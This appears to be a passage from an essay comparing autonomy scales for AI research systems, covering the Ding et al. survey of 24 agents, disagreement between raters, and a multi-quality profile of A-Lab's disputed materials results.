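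King has helped write three scales that disagree about AlphaFold 2, although he argues for one framework for autonomy in place of several overlapping ones. The system could be at any of three levels in his essay with Zenil. It is at Level 2 in his survey with Kramer, and it fits Level 1 of his latest scale because it performs one bounded task.

Even when a scale separates autonomy from the other qualities, someone still has to check whether a system is as autonomous as claimed. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence in the published papers and released code of 24 systems, mostly for AI research. They recorded which stages of research each system automated and the highest level of autonomy it reached. They considered who chooses the next action, who judges the evidence, whether the system acts without approval, whether it revises its hypotheses,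 and whether outsiders can inspect what it did.

Nine systems reached their Level 4, the closed loop, but the loops responded to very different things:

- In seven systems, including both versions of The AI Scientist, an internal score, a benchmark or an automated reviewer drove the next step. Ding and colleagues call these loops *mechanical*.
- The developers of one system, Claw AI Lab, claimed a closed loop, but what they released did not show how results fed back into the next step.
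- In one system, CAMEO, a physical measurement of a material determined the next experiment. CAMEO dates from 2020 and does not use a language model.

Ding and colleagues excluded ChatBattery from this last group because testing came at the end. The language-model system proposed a battery material, which chemists then made and tested. A test at that stage can confirm that an idea works, but it can't correct the choices that led to it.

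The survey found no language-model system whose loop depended on outside evidence. This finding doesn't extend to all of science, because only five of the 24 systems in the sample came from outside AI research. GPT-5's work at Ginkgo, which was not in the sample, would probably have qualified because measurements of real proteins shaped each new set of mixtures. The finding is more worrying for AI research. Twenty of the 24 teams released their code, but only nine released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run, so outsiders can often see how a system is supposed to work but can't check what happened when it ran.

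### The case for a single level

People who make rules need thresholds, and a threshold requires ordered levels. A regulator can require a driver to stay attentive below SAE Level 3, and a research facility can require a formal safety case before it installs anything at BASE Level 4, as Le Houx recommends. A description with seven separate entries provides no threshold until somebody decides how much each entry matters. Even a crude scale is more informative than the word "autonomous", which Le Houx points out researchers use for everything from a simple feedback controller to an agent that plans its own experiments.

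A single level also makes change over time easier to follow. Anthropic could track the share of its AI development led by Claude because it gave every task one automation level. A profile for each of several hundred kinds of task would have given the company far more detail but no simple trend.

Scientists can use a numbered scale to specify partial automation as easily as full automation, though critics may worry that the numbering encourages laboratories to aim for the top. The five levels in *AutoResearch AI* show how control and responsibility are divided, and the paper states that they do not rank how desirable the systems are. Toyota Research Institute researchers proposed a scale from L0 to L5, even though the institute reports a survey of materials scientists, with 102 responses, in which some described uses where they preferred partial automation to a full self-driving laboratory.

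The weakest part of the defence is the claim that levels are easy to assign. King and Zenil made this a requirement for any scheme, but in their own essay they suggest that theorem provers may belong at their Level 3 and then give a theorem prover as an example of Level 4. Ding and colleagues tested this more directly by having a second person independently rate ten of their systems. The two raters agreed on the level of autonomy for only five, compared with 90% agreement on what the developers had released. The second rater had read only the abstracts, and with ten systems the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. Even so, busy readers often see only the abstract, and the test does not support the claim that levels are obvious.

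Developers also have an interest in how their systems are rated. *AutoSciLab* (2024) presents a system for finding interpretable scientific laws and rates it at Level 4 of the six-level scale. Kramer and colleagues have since published two versions of their survey that still list no system at that level. AutoSciLab's examples include projectile motion, a simple model of magnetism and the control of light with tiny structures. This range gives some support to a claim of breadth, but solving demonstration problems does not show that the system chose its own goals.

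SAE International faced similar pressure from carmakers and responded with detailed rules and worked examples. The science scales are mostly a table and a few paragraphs. Ratings could be more consistent if the scales included borderline cases with the reasons for each decision, and if people who did not build a system rated it.

### Grading A-Lab both ways

A-Lab's single grade, Level 3, means that it ran a closed loop in one restricted domain, as Adam did, but did not meet the conditions for Level 4. The grade does not indicate whether its results were correct or new.

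A profile based on King's categories contains much more:

| Quality | What it covers | A-Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How much people intervene | King's Level 3; people chose the targets and A-Lab chose the recipes |
| Capability | How well the system performs | It made 36 of 57 targets, by the corrected count |
| Generality | The range of fields and kinds of knowledge it can handle | Inorganic powders that survive in air |
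| Scale | The number of hypotheses, experiments and laboratories | 353 recipes in 17 days, in one laboratory |
| Reliability | How often and how badly it goes wrong | Its developers later judged four reported successes inconclusive, and outside chemists disputed many more |
| Significance | The importance of its discoveries | Low for new materials, since the critics found none |
| Risk | The possible harm from failure or misuse | Probably modest, since the targets excluded radioactive and toxic elements |

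The profile would have prevented much of the confusion about A-Lab, because it lists making a compound and discovering one in separate rows. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* recommends the same distinction, describing A-Lab as having made target compounds under the corrected criteria, without calling them 43 new materials.

But the profile does not show whether A-Lab is more advanced than Adam. A-Lab tested far more hypotheses, if each recipe counts as one, while Adam found genes that biologists had been unable to identify. Which one ranks higher depends on whether the reader cares more about speed or new knowledge. The rows also differ in reliability, which the profile does not show. The count of 36 comes from A-Lab's developers, the verdict on new materials comes from their critics, and the entry for risk is an estimate. For many laboratories, several rows would be blank.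 Xu and colleagues mark such gaps as unrecorded in their comparison of 28 systems, because a system may have an ability that no one has reported.

The profile's autonomy row is still a single level, so it has the same weakness as any other single level. Xu and colleagues assess the people and machines together so that a label does not hide who is responsible for objectives, ambiguity, recovery and confirmation. At A-Lab, people set the objectives, repaired the equipment and eventually confirmed the products. Software alone handled the ambiguity, by deciding during the run which compound an X-ray pattern represented. The disputed results came from those decisions, and a mistake in them could also affect the next experiments. The profile puts the software's freedom to interpret the patterns under autonomy and its mistakes under reliability, so it does not show how the two are connected.
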